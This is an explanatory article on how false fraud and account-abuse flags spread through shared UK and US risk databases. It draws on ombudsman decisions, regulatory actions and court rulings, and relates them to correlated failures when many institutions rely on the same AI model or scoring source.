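# How errors spread through shared risk databases, and what this shows about correlated AI failures

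## How one false flag reaches many institutions

A shared risk database holds warnings about people and firms. Many institutions, including banks, shops, employers and governments, add to these databases and consult them when deciding whom to accept as a customer, hire or let through. Each warning is called a flag. The institution that places a flag is the filer, and an institution that consults it when deciding about someone is a user. A flag is false if the person or firm did not do what it describes, and every user that looks up that person or firm sees the false flag.

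In a case that became public in January 2025, the British bank TSB recorded a fraud victim as a fraudster. Santander closed the victim's accounts there because of the entry. Correcting the error took a year and a journalist's intervention, according to a consumer-forum post by Nebulous2 (2025), *Banks and fraud markers*.

Institutions can also make the same mistakes without sharing a database, because they buy the same score or build on the same AI model. The two situations look alike to a person whom every institution refuses, but they require different fixes.

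### The path of a flag

TSB's entry was in the National Fraud Database, which the not-for-profit Cifas runs for its more than 775 members, including banks, insurers and telecoms firms. A flag in the database is called a marker. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms. Its 2025 decision *DRN-5837390* describes most of the path that another TSB marker took.

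Ms D opened a TSB account in February 2024. On 1 March, a stranger's standing order paid £800 into it with the reference "CARE FEES". Ms D's grandmother had paid her £800 under that reference for years, and the grandmother's payment arrived four days later. On 6 March, the stranger's bank, Nationwide, told TSB that the stranger had never authorized the first payment.

TSB, the filer, then asked Ms D to explain the money. She did not know the payer and had already withdrawn £50. TSB disliked her answer, decided that she was complicit and closed the account. The ombudsman thought a glitch or a mistake in setting up the grandmother's standing order was a more likely explanation. This is the error of wrong judgment, because TSB drew a mistaken inference from a real suspicious payment. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set a standard of proof to prevent this error. The filer needs reasonable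 grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud, evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous", and conduct that fits a defined case type. With some exceptions, the filer must also have refused or withdrawn a product because of the fraud. The ombudsman found that TSB's evidence did not meet the standard.

The filer then has to record the judgment as an entry and choose a code for it. TSB chose "misuse of facility". The same database also holds entries about innocent people, because the Principles tell members to record victims for their own protection and to distinguish them clearly from suspects. A wrong code can therefore label a victim as a suspect, as happened to the TSB and Santander customer. Some entries should not have been made at all. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5574264*, Cynergy Bank admitted that it had added a marker by mistake, and the marker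 stayed on for two months.

A user who searches the database must match an entry to the person applying. Cifas lists names, addresses, dates of birth, contact details and device identifiers among the data that members process. If two people have similar details, a user can match an entry to the wrong person. This error is worse when an impostor uses somebody's real name and address, because a flag for the impostor's conduct then matches the real person exactly, and more careful matching makes the error more likely. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4938196*, TSB closed the account of a Mr O because two other firms had filed markers against him and his company. Mr O reported that he was a victim of identity theft.

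The member that finds the marker then decides what to do. The Principles don't require it to refuse a flagged applicant, but it must interpret the data proportionately, according to the product and its own appetite for risk. Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* describes refusals and closures as following an investigation. In practice, though, many providers are likely to reject anyone with a marker, even though the database is not technically a blacklist, according to Lipson's *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer organization Which?. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has found similar behavior in partnerships where authorities and banks exchange alerts. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) reports cases in which banks that received an alert ended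 the customer relationship when they could have managed the risk. Ms D learned of her marker only when another bank closed her account, and other providers then turned her down.

An entry that was reasonable when it was filed can also become out of date, and Cifas can keep a record of someone considered a fraud risk for up to six years. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4003502*, Halifax suspected that an impostor had applied in the name of a Mr B and recorded him as a victim of impersonation. Mr B then showed that the application was his own, but Halifax kept the entry, saying that it protected him. The ombudsman called this illogical because, without an impersonation, there was no longer a reason for the entry. Mr B also had evidence that other firms had turned him down. The ombudsman said that a victim entry should lead to closer checks, and that Mr B would have to complain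 separately about any firm that had misread it.

Finally, a flag can be copied into other databases. Debt Camel's *Is your name in a fraud database?* lists three large UK databases that warn lenders about fraudulent applications: Cifas, National Hunter and Sira. This is why the ombudsman told TSB to delete Ms D's marker and anything it had added to another fraud database. An institution can also file a new flag because of an old suspicion. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*, a Mr G applied to Santander for a loan in July 2024, and his details matched ones that had appeared in fraudulent applications to other firms. Santander filed a "false identity" marker without establishing whether this application was fraudulent. The application was genuine, and the marker caused Mr G trouble with his remortgage. Another institution could easily mistake Santander's entry for a second,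 independent finding, and deleting the older records would not delete it.

### Three ways to share an error

All of these are errors in a shared record. To correct one, the filer must change or delete the entry, and someone must then track down the copies and the decisions based on it. That can be slow, but there is a specific entry to correct and an identifiable institution that filed it. One filer can still affect many people, because it may get many entries wrong. Credit Strategy's *Bank of Ireland UK reprimanded for inaccurate data on customers accounts* reports that, according to the UK data regulator, one bank's mistake could have caused misery for thousands of people, some of whom might have lost mortgages, loans or phone contracts.

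With a shared calculation, many institutions run the same formula or model, or buy its output, and every fact on file about a person may be right while the score is wrong. Deleting a record doesn't fix this. The supplier has to repair the formula and recompute the scores, and each institution has to reopen the decisions it based on the wrong ones. The person refused may never suspect a common cause. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, point out that someone who applies to two employers reasonably expects two separate evaluations, but receives the same score twice if both employers use one model.

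Errors can coincide even when every institution has its own model, because the developers may have trained those models on the same data or adapted them from the same foundation model (a large, general AI model that many organizations adapt or build products on). The models may then fail on the same people, even though their outputs differ. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tests the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that when systems share components, more people will be failed by every system. The paper's experiments gave the hypothesis only mixed support. Where the hypothesis holds, the fault does not lie in one database entry or one formula. Either each deployer (an organization that uses such a system in its own decisions) would have to find and fix the mistake in its own model, or the supplier of the shared data or foundation model would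 have to change it and everyone who built on it would have to rebuild.

Researchers have terms for the last two situations. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, and its opposite, polyculture, means that they use different ones. An earlier definition of monoculture covered only identical algorithms, but Bommasani and colleagues widened it in a 2022 paper to include systems built in similar ways. Outcome homogenization is the extent to which the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In the extreme case, called systemic rejection, every institution a person applies to refuses them.

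Some systemic rejection would happen by luck alone, and some is deserved, as when a would-be lawyer has not passed the bar exam. So researchers compare the observed rate with an independence baseline, the rate they would expect if each institution kept its actual refusal rate but decided independently. The 2026 hiring paper by Bommasani and colleagues illustrates this with three firms. The observed rate is how often all three reject the same applicant. The baseline is how often three randomly chosen applicants, each sent to a different firm, are all rejected. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would if the decisions were independent.

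### Ten institutions, one applicant

Suppose ten institutions each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and a good applicant tries all ten. If the institutions err independently, the chance that all ten refuse the applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten take their answer from one shared source with the same 10% error rate, the chance is one in ten. Good applicants average one wrongful refusal each in both cases (10 × 0.1 = 1), but with the shared source, one in ten is refused everywhere and the rest are never refused.

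Most real arrangements lie somewhere between. Let *e* be the error rate and *k* the number of institutions. With probability *c* the shared source settles a person's case everywhere; otherwise each institution judges independently. Then

P(all refuse) = c·e + (1 − c)·e^k

With *c* = 0.3, *e* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, the first term is 0.03 and the second is 0.00000000007. The chance that all ten institutions refuse is therefore 3%, even though the shared source determines the outcome in only 30% of cases. This is about 300 million times the chance if their errors were independent.

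| Arrangement | No wrongful refusals | One to nine | All ten | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment | 34.9% | 65.1% | 0.00000001% | 1 |
| Shared source in 30% of cases | 51.4% | 45.6% | 3% | 1 |
| Shared source in every case | 90% | 0% | 10% | 1 |

The first column of figures matters as much as the third. Under independent judgment, about two in three good applicants are wrongly refused at least once, but they can usually find another institution that accepts them. Under full sharing, nine in ten never notice a problem, while every institution refuses the tenth.

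Applying to more institutions soon stops helping much, because each further application divides the second term of the formula by ten and leaves the first unchanged. At *c* = 0.3, the chance of being refused everywhere is 3.7% after two applications and 3.07% after three, and it never drops below 3%.

The 3% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the shared source decides a person's case at all ten institutions or at none. If each institution instead relied on the source separately, 30% of the time, the chance that all ten refuse would fall to about five in a million. That is far below 3%, but still tens of thousands of times higher than if the ten decisions were independent. A fraud flag is probably closer to the 3% case, because Cifas members check the database before they provide a service and so all see the same entry about the same applicant, though they may not all follow it.

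The example also assumes that separate human judgments are independent, but hiring managers at different companies may want the same things or share the same prejudices, as Bommasani and colleagues (2022) acknowledge. The baseline is therefore useful for comparison but doesn't describe life before algorithms. The example holds the error rate at 10%, though a shared source might be more or less accurate than the judgments it replaces. It also lets the number of acceptances vary. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether employers share a source or judge separately.

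### Why institutions share at all

A fraudster whom one bank refuses can try the next. FATF's *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) explains that a single institution sees only part of a pattern of transactions, and that criminals spread their business over several institutions to keep it that way. Singapore's financial regulator built COSMIC, a platform on which banks warn each other about customers who show several signs of illicit activity. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill introduced to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*, the regulator wanted to stop criminals from avoiding detection by moving between institutions. Cifas says that fraudsters look for whichever organization has the weakest defenses, whether it sells loans or phone contracts.

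The ten-institution example also shows the benefit of sharing flags. If each bank independently catches 90% of fraudsters, a fraudster who tries ten banks has a 65% chance of getting past at least one. If the first bank that catches the fraudster files a flag that all the others obey, the fraudster can get in only by fooling the first bank tried, and the chance falls to 10%. A false flag shuts an innocent person out of all ten banks by the same mechanism, so making banks ignore flags would remove the protection along with the harm. Lipson, whose investigation is otherwise critical, accepts that most Cifas markers are correct and do stop scammers from moving to a new provider. Cifas says its members prevent more than £1 billion in losses a year.

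British law now encourages more of this. Since January 2024, firms subject to money-laundering rules have been protected from confidentiality claims and civil liability when they warn each other about a customer, and some of them may do so through a third party's database. Under the government's *Guidance on the information sharing measures*, updated in October 2025, a firm may upload a warning to such a database only if it has itself decided to refuse, restrict or drop the customer. This condition keeps out unsupported rumours but does not require the firm's decision to be right, and TSB would have met it in Ms D's case.

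Sharing information can also clear people. FATF observed in its 2022 report that information from another institution may show that an odd-looking transaction was innocent. This requires institutions to share their evidence as well as their conclusions. When TSB contacted Nationwide again in December 2024, Nationwide replied that it had refunded its customer "as fraud" and had no record of how the payment was set up.

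## Check-writing and bank-account databases in the United States

American banks and shops share warnings through private companies that sell reports on how people have handled checks and bank accounts. ChexSystems and Early Warning Services mainly help banks decide whether to open an account, while TeleCheck and Certegy mainly help shops decide whether to accept a check. Banks originally used the account databases to warn each other about fraud. In *Account Screening Consumer Reporting Agencies*, a 2015 report for two American nonprofits, Wu and Plat argue that the databases have since become a much wider barrier to opening an account, because most entries concern overdrafts.

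### What the databases hold

A ChexSystems entry records that a bank closed an account and labels the reason, but contains little else. In the sample report that ChexSystems (2025) provides for consumers, a fictional bank has filed an entry labelled "suspected fraud activity". The entry gives the customer's name, address and Social Security number, the account number, the closure date, the $175.79 that the bank wrote off and the status "unpaid". It does not describe what the customer did or why the bank was suspicious. If the customer pays, the filer does not have to remove a true entry, but must update its status to "paid" or "settled".

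The four companies differ in their owners, their customers and what they record, according to the *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. The list relies on the companies' own descriptions.

| Database | Owner | Main records | Known filers | Users | How long entries stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
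| ChexSystems | Fidelity National Information Services | Account applications, openings and closures, with reasons for closure | Banks, credit unions, Certegy | Mainly banks and credit unions, also some lenders | Five years for closures, four for returned checks |
| Early Warning Services | Seven large banks | Account history and suspected fraud | Banks | Banks, shops, payment processors, lenders | Generally five years |
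| TeleCheck | Fiserv | Check-writing and other checking-account information | Its debt-collection affiliate, among others | Shops, banks, lenders | Up to seven years for most negative entries, the legal limit |
| Certegy | Variant Equity Advisors | Returned checks | Shops and other businesses | Shops, casinos, health and transport firms, government, banks | Up to seven years for most negative entries, the legal limit |

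The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also gives the five-year figure for the two account databases on its page *How long does negative information stay on ChexSystems and/or EWS consumer reports?* (2021).

Wu and Plat cite Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) surveys from 2008 and 2011 which found that over 80% of banks used one of these databases when deciding whether to open an account, though the share may have changed since. Banks can also buy a score, such as ChexSystems' QualiFile, which predicts whether an applicant's account will go bad within a year and sometimes draws on credit history and public records too. A false entry can therefore reach a bank twice, as a flag in the database report and as part of the score.

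### From a closed account to a refusal

Wu and Plat describe a retail worker in Brooklyn who took out several online payday loans, some of them illegal under New York law. The lenders collected by debiting the worker's bank account, sometimes every week, which caused several overdrafts. The worker brought the balance back to zero and told the bank to close the account. The bank agreed but continued to give the lenders access to it. They tried to debit the account 55 times in two months, and the bank charged more than $1,500 in overdraft fees. When the worker could not pay the fees, the bank closed the account and filed an entry with ChexSystems.

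The entry prevented the worker from opening an account elsewhere. Another bank would have seen an accurate record of a closed account with money owing, but not that the first bank had caused the debt by ignoring an instruction to close the account. The worker later successfully sued the first bank under a law on electronic payments.

A second bank's response to an entry depends on its policy. In the FDIC's 2011 survey, 25% of banks automatically rejected an applicant with a negative report, while 49% left the decision to the branch manager. An entry is therefore less decisive than the shared source in the ten-institution example. If an applicant picked three banks at random, the chance that all three had a policy of automatic rejection would be less than 2%. But this calculation gives a small bank the same weight as a national one, and branch managers who read the same words, "suspected fraud",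 may well reach the same conclusion.

The available estimates suggest that many people cannot open an account. ChexSystems' parent company estimated in 2012 that 5% of applicants could not qualify for an account at all. Andera, which processed online applications, extrapolated from its own rejection rate to estimate that banks refused 2.3 million online applicants that year because of these reports. Wu and Plat found no national statistics on how many people the databases keep out of banking. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed survey* (2026) reports that 6% of American adults had no account in 2025, but this figure is a poor substitute because it includes people who avoid banks because of fees or mistrust.

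Most of these refusals do not come from false flags. Researchers at Harvard Business School estimated that overdrafts caused 97.5% of involuntary account closures and fraud only 2.5%. But the size of an overdraft debt can depend on the order in which the reporting bank processes payments. Wu and Plat reproduce an example in which a customer with $750 makes ten payments totalling $893. If the bank processes the payments in the order the customer made them, only the last one overdraws the account, and the customer owes one $34 fee. If the bank processes the largest first, eight payments overdraw the account and the fees come to $272. A database would record a debt of $177 in the first case and $415 in the second, although the customer made the same payments in both.

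Filers also differ in what they report. Richard Cordray, then the CFPB's director, told a 2014 forum that some banks closed an overdrawn account after 30 days and others after 120. Some reported every loss, while others ignored losses below $50 or $100. There was no common definition of "fraud" or "account abuse". Bankers at the forum complained that they could not tell what another bank's label meant, and a user often has only the label to go on.

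### How victims get fraud flags

The entries that do concern fraud sometimes name the wrong party. In December 2011 a New Yorker who lived on disability benefits reported a missing debit card. Somebody had deposited fraudulent checks into the account and withdrawn money against them, and the bank charged the customer $1,500 for the loss. The customer swore an affidavit and gave the bank a police report. The bank had the customer open a new account, then took $733 in benefits from it, apparently because it had rejected the fraud claim. Another bank refused the customer an account because of what the first bank had reported to ChexSystems. The first bank withdrew the entry after the customer complained to the CFPB, and it returned the $733 after a Wall Street Journal article. TSB later made a similar mistake with Ms D.

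A label can also be true and still mislead. A lawyer in Chicago told Wu and Plat about a client who deposited a check from a mother-in-law. The bank suspected fraud and later concluded that there had been none, but the database still listed "suspected" fraud, and other banks turned the client away. The lawyer called this a dilemma because the bank really had suspected fraud. Such an entry records only that a bank once had a suspicion, so it remains true even after the bank clears the customer.

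Identity theft can get a person flagged even if they have never had a bank account. A summer employment program in Los Angeles helped 180 young people apply for accounts, and banks turned down 40 of them because of negative histories. Some admitted to old overdrafts, but many said they had never opened an account. Staff suspected that older adults had used the young people's identities, though Wu and Plat do not report any confirmation. Most of the individual stories in their report come from lawyers and advocates, whose clients are people with problems, so the stories are better evidence of how false flags arise than of how often they do.

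### A check declined at the checkout

The check databases work faster, and one shop's report can lead another shop to decline a good check. Suppose a thief steals a checkbook and writes a $100 check to a shop. The bank returns the check unpaid, and the shop reports it to Certegy. A month later the checkbook's owner, who has plenty of money in the account, writes an $87 check at a different shop. That shop checks with Certegy, finds the unpaid check on record, and declines the payment. The shop must give the owner a notice that names the database. TeleCheck's consumer website has a tool for looking up the code that comes with a declined check.

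Somebody whose check is refused can still pay with a card or cash. Jessica Rich, then head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was more worried about older people and those without credit cards, who might be unable to buy food or medicine.

Certegy passes records of returned checks and shops' inquiries to ChexSystems, which keeps the check records for four years and the inquiries for two. The thief's $100 check could therefore show up when the victim next applies for a bank account. The victim would then have to deal with two companies, and ChexSystems, in its sample report, refers people with questions about these records back to Certegy.

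### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act provides

All four companies are "consumer reporting agencies" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that also governs ordinary credit reports. The Act places duties on the databases, their users and filers, which it calls "furnishers". Whether it covers scores from AI hiring tools is a separate question.

Anyone who refuses a person because of a report must send them an adverse-action notice, which names the database and gives its contact details. Except in employment decisions, people usually get no warning before the refusal. The person can then get a free copy of their file, and the large national databases must also provide one every year on request. The copy shows which bank or shop filed each entry, so the person can use it with the notice to trace the refusal to its source.

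The person may dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The database must investigate, unless the dispute is frivolous, and must correct or delete anything wrong or unverifiable, usually within 30 days. The filer must also investigate and, if it finds a mistake, correct the entry and notify every database to which it sent the information. If the investigation goes against the person, they can add a statement of up to 100 words to the file. They may also be able to sue for damages.

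A person can complain directly to the filer, and the law forbids a filer to keep reporting information it has learned is wrong, but only government agencies can enforce that duty. A federal appeals court explained in *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc* (2026; full text on FindLaw) that an individual can sue a filer for a poor investigation only after disputing the entry through the database. Someone who complains only to the bank that made the mistake therefore cannot sue over its answer. The CFPB advises people to dispute the entry with the database first and then with the bank.

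### Why the filer can confirm its own mistake

When someone disputes an entry, the database operator doesn't have the evidence behind it, so it asks the filer. The filer looks at its own records, which contain the original mistake, and replies that the entry matches them. If the operator accepts that reply as the result of its own investigation, nobody has checked whether the records are right.

Wu and Plat describe a New Yorker who deposited several large checks, waited for them to clear and wrote a $22,000 check for a car. The account held enough money, but the bank refused to honor the check and, because of its own internal errors, began reporting "account abuse" to ChexSystems. The customer disputed the flag three times, and each time both the bank and ChexSystems left it in place. When the customer asked, as the Act allows, how ChexSystems had investigated, the company replied that it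 was unsure what information was in dispute.

In a court case against Early Warning Services, a victim of identity theft said that the company had sent the same stock reply at least three times, even as the victim supplied more evidence. The judge observed that the messages showed no effort to learn whether the person named on the account or a thief had opened it. Checking with the bank again could not have settled that, because the bank's file had the same name on it either way.

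The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, sees the same pattern at the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. It compares them to a judge who always rules for the defendant, and blames their business model, in which the banks and debt collectors that supply and buy the information are the paying customers. Early Warning has even closer ties to banks, because banks own it.

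The companies that run the databases have reason to be wary of disputes. The CFPB warns consumers about "credit repair" firms that promise to clear a file by disputing accurate entries or inventing identity theft. A database that deleted every entry someone denied would soon be useless against fraud. The companies also have no witnesses or documents of their own, while the filer usually has both. Still, the Act requires them to investigate, and asking the filer for its evidence would be more thorough than asking whether it stands by the entry.

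### The cases against Certegy and TeleCheck

The FTC alleged that both check databases had broken the Act's rules on disputes. Its August 2013 complaint against Certegy accused the company of trying to make consumers reinvestigate disputes themselves, according to Ad Law Access' *FTC Settles FCRA Charges Against Certegy for $3.5 Million* (2013). The law firm Hunton adds that Certegy allegedly failed to track the outcomes of disputes properly, and so did not delete wrong information promptly. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked reasonable procedures for accuracy and had no streamlined way for people to request their free annual report.

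Certegy also supplied information to other databases, and the FTC accused it of having no reasonable written policies on the accuracy of that information. This was the agency's first case under the Furnisher Rule, which took effect in 2010. Poor controls at one database can let an error, such as a record of the thief's $100 check, spread to the next.

The complaint against TeleCheck followed in January 2014. The FTC alleged that TeleCheck had refused to investigate some disputes, had been slow to correct errors and had not taken reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. It also brought charges against TeleCheck's affiliate TRS Recovery Services, which collected debts that TeleCheck had taken on and gave TeleCheck information about the debtors. The FTC again alleged poor tracking of disputes, which Hunton notes increased the risk of wrong information staying in people's files.

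Each company agreed to pay a $3.5 million penalty and change its practices. Each penalty equalled the second-largest the FTC had obtained under the Act at the time. Both cases settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Civil penalties go to the government, so any shopper whose check one of these companies had wrongly blocked received none of this money.

### How common the errors are

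The best-known American error rates are for credit reports, not check-writing or bank-account files. For a 2012 report to Congress, the FTC studied credit reports from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A research team helped 1,001 randomly selected people review their reports, 2,968 in all, and dispute anything that looked materially wrong. About 26% found a possible error, and 21% got at least one report changed as a result. The team then had the corrected reports rescored. A score changed for 13% of participants, and about 5% saw an increase large enough to put them in a better risk category, which could have meant cheaper credit.

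The 21% is hard to interpret because the study treated an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report after a dispute. The figure leaves out every mistake that a filer wrongly confirmed, and may include some correct entries that a bureau removed because nobody verified them. The study looked for wrong records, not miscalculated scores like Equifax's in 2022.

In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up on 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favor. Of the 121, 37 accepted that the disputed information was right, while 84, nearly 70%, still thought some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up. The 84 may have been mistaken, but the official outcome of their disputes did little to persuade them.

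People still rely on these old figures. In February 2026 the National Consumer Law Center used the 2012 rates to estimate that 6 million Californians have errors in their credit reports and that 1.5 million have serious ones. It also cited the 2.7 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports that the CFPB received in 2024, 85% of all complaints to the agency. These complaints don't measure the error rate, because some are unfounded and many people with errors never complain.

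The 2012 rates also don't apply to ChexSystems or Early Warning. Those databases have different filers and mostly record negative events, and at the time of Wu and Plat's report they lacked the standard reporting format that the credit bureaus use. Wu and Plat give no error rate for them. The National Consumer Law Center says they have significant accuracy problems, and wants California to supervise them because, in its view, the Trump administration has sidelined the CFPB.

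### When a false flag gives a right to damages

Two court decisions limit what people can recover when these procedures fail. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a TransUnion product that checked only customers' first and last names against a US Treasury list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. Wu and Plat had already described how such products flagged people with common Latino or Muslim names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer saw a possible match and refused to sell to him.

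Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. By five votes to four, the Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages for TransUnion's failure to use reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate. The other 6,332 had a false alert on file that no business had received.

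Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that federal courts can award damages only for a concrete harm of a kind courts have traditionally recognized. The closest traditional wrong was defamation, which requires the false statement to reach somebody else. On this view, an unsent alert is like an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The risk that the company will send the alert might justify an order to fix the file, but not damages if the company never sends it.

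Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to reasonable care over their own file, and that breaching a duty owed to an individual had traditionally been enough to sue. He also thought the risk was real, because TransUnion had sent reports on nearly a quarter of the group in only seven months. Justice Kagan added that the risk was not speculative, because TransUnion was in the business of selling credit reports.

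The majority's rule matches how a flag causes harm, because a business can't refuse someone over an entry it never sees. But it also means that most of the people in a database with a known matching fault have no claim for damages until a business sees the error. By then, the business may already have refused them an account or a car. The rule also reduces the damages a company could owe, in this case to damages for fewer than one in four of the people it had wrongly flagged.

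### When an error is too hard to check

The second decision concerns people whose flags did reach somebody. Robbin Ward lived in Colorado. His daughter used his driver's license and Social Security number to rent a home in Texas in his name, then failed to pay all the rent. The landlord passed the debt to a collection agency, National Credit Systems, which reported it to the credit bureaus as Ward's. He said he first learned of the debt when he tried to refinance his mortgage.

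Ward disputed the debt and sent an identity-theft report, a sworn statement and evidence that he lived and worked in Colorado. The agency found that the license on the rental application was his and that his daughter worked for the employer named there, and it kept the entry. A jury decided that the agency had negligently failed to investigate properly and awarded him $500,000 for emotional distress. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* upheld the verdict, but the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit overturned it on July 20, 2026.

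The appeals court began with the wording of the Act, which requires a filer to correct information only if it is inaccurate or incomplete. The court reasoned that if an entry is right, a careless investigation cannot have caused any harm. The person suing must therefore first prove an error that the filer could "objectively and readily" verify. A wrong digit qualifies, as does an error that can be shown by a simple application of law to known facts, but a dispute over whether somebody is telling the truth does not. Ward's daughter might have acted without his knowledge, but he might also have let her use his documents or covered for her afterwards. The court said that a filer is neither qualified nor required to decide which account is true.

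Ward could also cite the text of the Act, which requires filers to investigate when they receive a dispute, and to change, delete or block information that they cannot verify. Denver7, a Colorado television station, quoted Ward's lawyer as saying that the court had made up its test and that companies "no longer have to investigate" claims they cannot verify. That goes too far, because under the *Ward* opinion a filer must still investigate every dispute it receives from a database. But a duty that the injured person cannot enforce may have little effect. I think the trial judge had the better argument on verifiability. Whether Ward filled in the application or let his daughter do so is a question of fact, which the jury decided after hearing the evidence.

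The ruling matters for bank-account databases because the court relied on *Rozov v. Bank of America*, a 2025 case about this kind of flag. A customer deposited a fraudulent check, and the bank closed the account and reported it to a database. The customer claimed to be the victim and supplied a report made to the FBI. The Eleventh Circuit held that this did not make the customer's innocence readily verifiable, since "sifting perpetrator from victim is no easy process." That difficulty is real, but the bank also faces it when it files the flag. Under this test, the bank can act on suspicion and later treat the question of guilt as too hard to reopen. The British ombudsman, by contrast, reopened that question for Ms D.

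One argument for the stricter test is that if an unsupported claim of identity theft were enough, people could remove debts they really owed, and lenders would learn less from the files. The court also allowed that victims with better evidence might succeed. It distinguished a Florida case in which the Social Security number on a disputed car loan did not match the customer's, a discrepancy that anybody could check. This distinction helps victims whose impostors were careless, but does little for someone whose relative had the right documents.

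Four other federal appeals courts already used the same test. McGuireWoods' *Tenth Circuit Joins Growing Consensus* (2026), a law firm's note for filers, points out that judges will now decide whether an error is verifiable before a jury considers the investigation. It advises filers to seek an early end to lawsuits that depend on believing the customer over contrary evidence. The Tenth Circuit suggested that people in Ward's position could ask the police or a regulator to gather more proof, or could sue the filer for a declaration that they do not owe the debt and then use it to dispute the entry again.

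## The UK's National Fraud Database

American law sets out the duties of databases, filers and users to the person flagged. In Britain, most of these duties come from the rules of Cifas, a private membership body. General data protection law applies to Cifas, but Lipson points out that no statute deals specifically with it. Its nearly 800 members, which include financial firms, shops and public agencies, agree to file their fraud cases in the National Fraud Database. In return, they may search other members' cases before providing a product or hiring someone.

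### Victims and suspects in the same database

Members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). In most of these cases a criminal used somebody else's name or account, so the total is not the number of people accused of fraud.

| Type of case | What the filer believes happened | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity fraud | A criminal stole someone's details and used them | Over 242,000 |
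| Facility takeover | A criminal hijacked someone's existing account | Over 78,000 |
| Misuse of facility | The genuine account holder misused the account, for instance by moving stolen money | Over 106,000 |
| Other cases, such as false applications | In a false application, a genuine applicant lied or left out key details | About 18,000 |

The last figure is the total minus the other three. Identity fraud and takeovers make up 72% of cases, which leaves roughly 124,000 cases against genuine customers or applicants. The number of people accused may differ, because one case can name several people and one person can have several markers, as Mr O did when TSB closed his account.

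Members recorded more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, and 59% of them were identity fraud, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Cases involving money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, rose 69% from a year earlier to more than 13,000. More than half of these cases involved people under 30, and 17% involved people under 21. A marker can last six years, so a student who gets one from a bank at 20 may still have it at 26.

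Members record victims of identity theft, and people who fear impersonation can also sign up for protective registration, which lasts two years. Cifas warns that the extra checks may cause a slight delay. For a victim, the protection is usually worth the delay, as long as whoever files the record chooses the right code and whoever reads it understands it correctly.

### What a member needs before it files

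A filer has to meet the four-part standard of proof that TSB failed to meet in Ms D's case. The last part requires the filer to have refused or withdrawn a product because of the fraud, unless it is obliged to provide the product or the person has already had the full benefit of it. A bank therefore can't normally file a marker against a doubtful customer while keeping the account open to watch it.

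A filer needs evidence that a suspected mule knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime. This is often the hardest thing to prove, and firms told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, that they struggle to show it conclusively. The FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD) and money mule account* (2025) reports on cases at 13 firms and is the best independent evidence in the database's favor. Where firms had filed markers, the FCA found that they had investigated thoroughly and met the standard. It was less satisfied with their treatment of vulnerable customers, because in most instances firms' conclusions did not mention vulnerabilities they had recorded themselves.

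The FCA worried more about missing markers than about false ones. Between January 2022 and September 2023, 25 firms dropped 194,084 customers as money mules but reported only 37% of them to the database. One firm reported 6% and others more than 66%. Some had internal policies against filing on certain age groups or small losses. The FCA also reviewed a sample of mules whom firms had decided not to report, and thought nearly a third of them should have been reported. Two people who did the same thing can therefore face very different consequences, depending on where they banked.

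Losing an account is much more common than getting a marker. Firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, ten times as many as in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026).

A filer does not have to warn the person named in a marker. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5854936*, a business owner only learned of a marker when applying for a bank account in March 2025. Audi Financial Services had filed it because somebody had applied for car finance in the owner's name with falsified payslips and bank statements. The owner's credit file showed no sign of it. Filing can also be automatic. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-checking software, advertises in *How automated fraud decisioning helps car finance companies* that one car lender's system files cases to Cifas itself, which lets the lender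 meet its obligation to share cases "without employing manual processes". These cases must still meet the standard of proof, so the filer has to build it into the software's rules.

### The TSB and Santander case

TSB mistakenly logged a victim of identity fraud as the perpetrator, and Santander later closed the victim's accounts. The Guardian reported the case on January 20, 2025, and Nebulous2 posted a summary on a consumer forum the same day.

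The victim was not a TSB customer and so could not take TSB to the ombudsman. Many victims of impersonation must be in the same position, since an impostor can use their details at a bank they have never dealt with. But the ombudsman did consider the business owner's complaint in the Audi case, even though the owner denied applying for finance, because it treated reporting the marker as part of a lender's rights and duties under a regulated credit agreement. Whether a victim can reach the ombudsman may therefore depend on which product the impostor tried to get.

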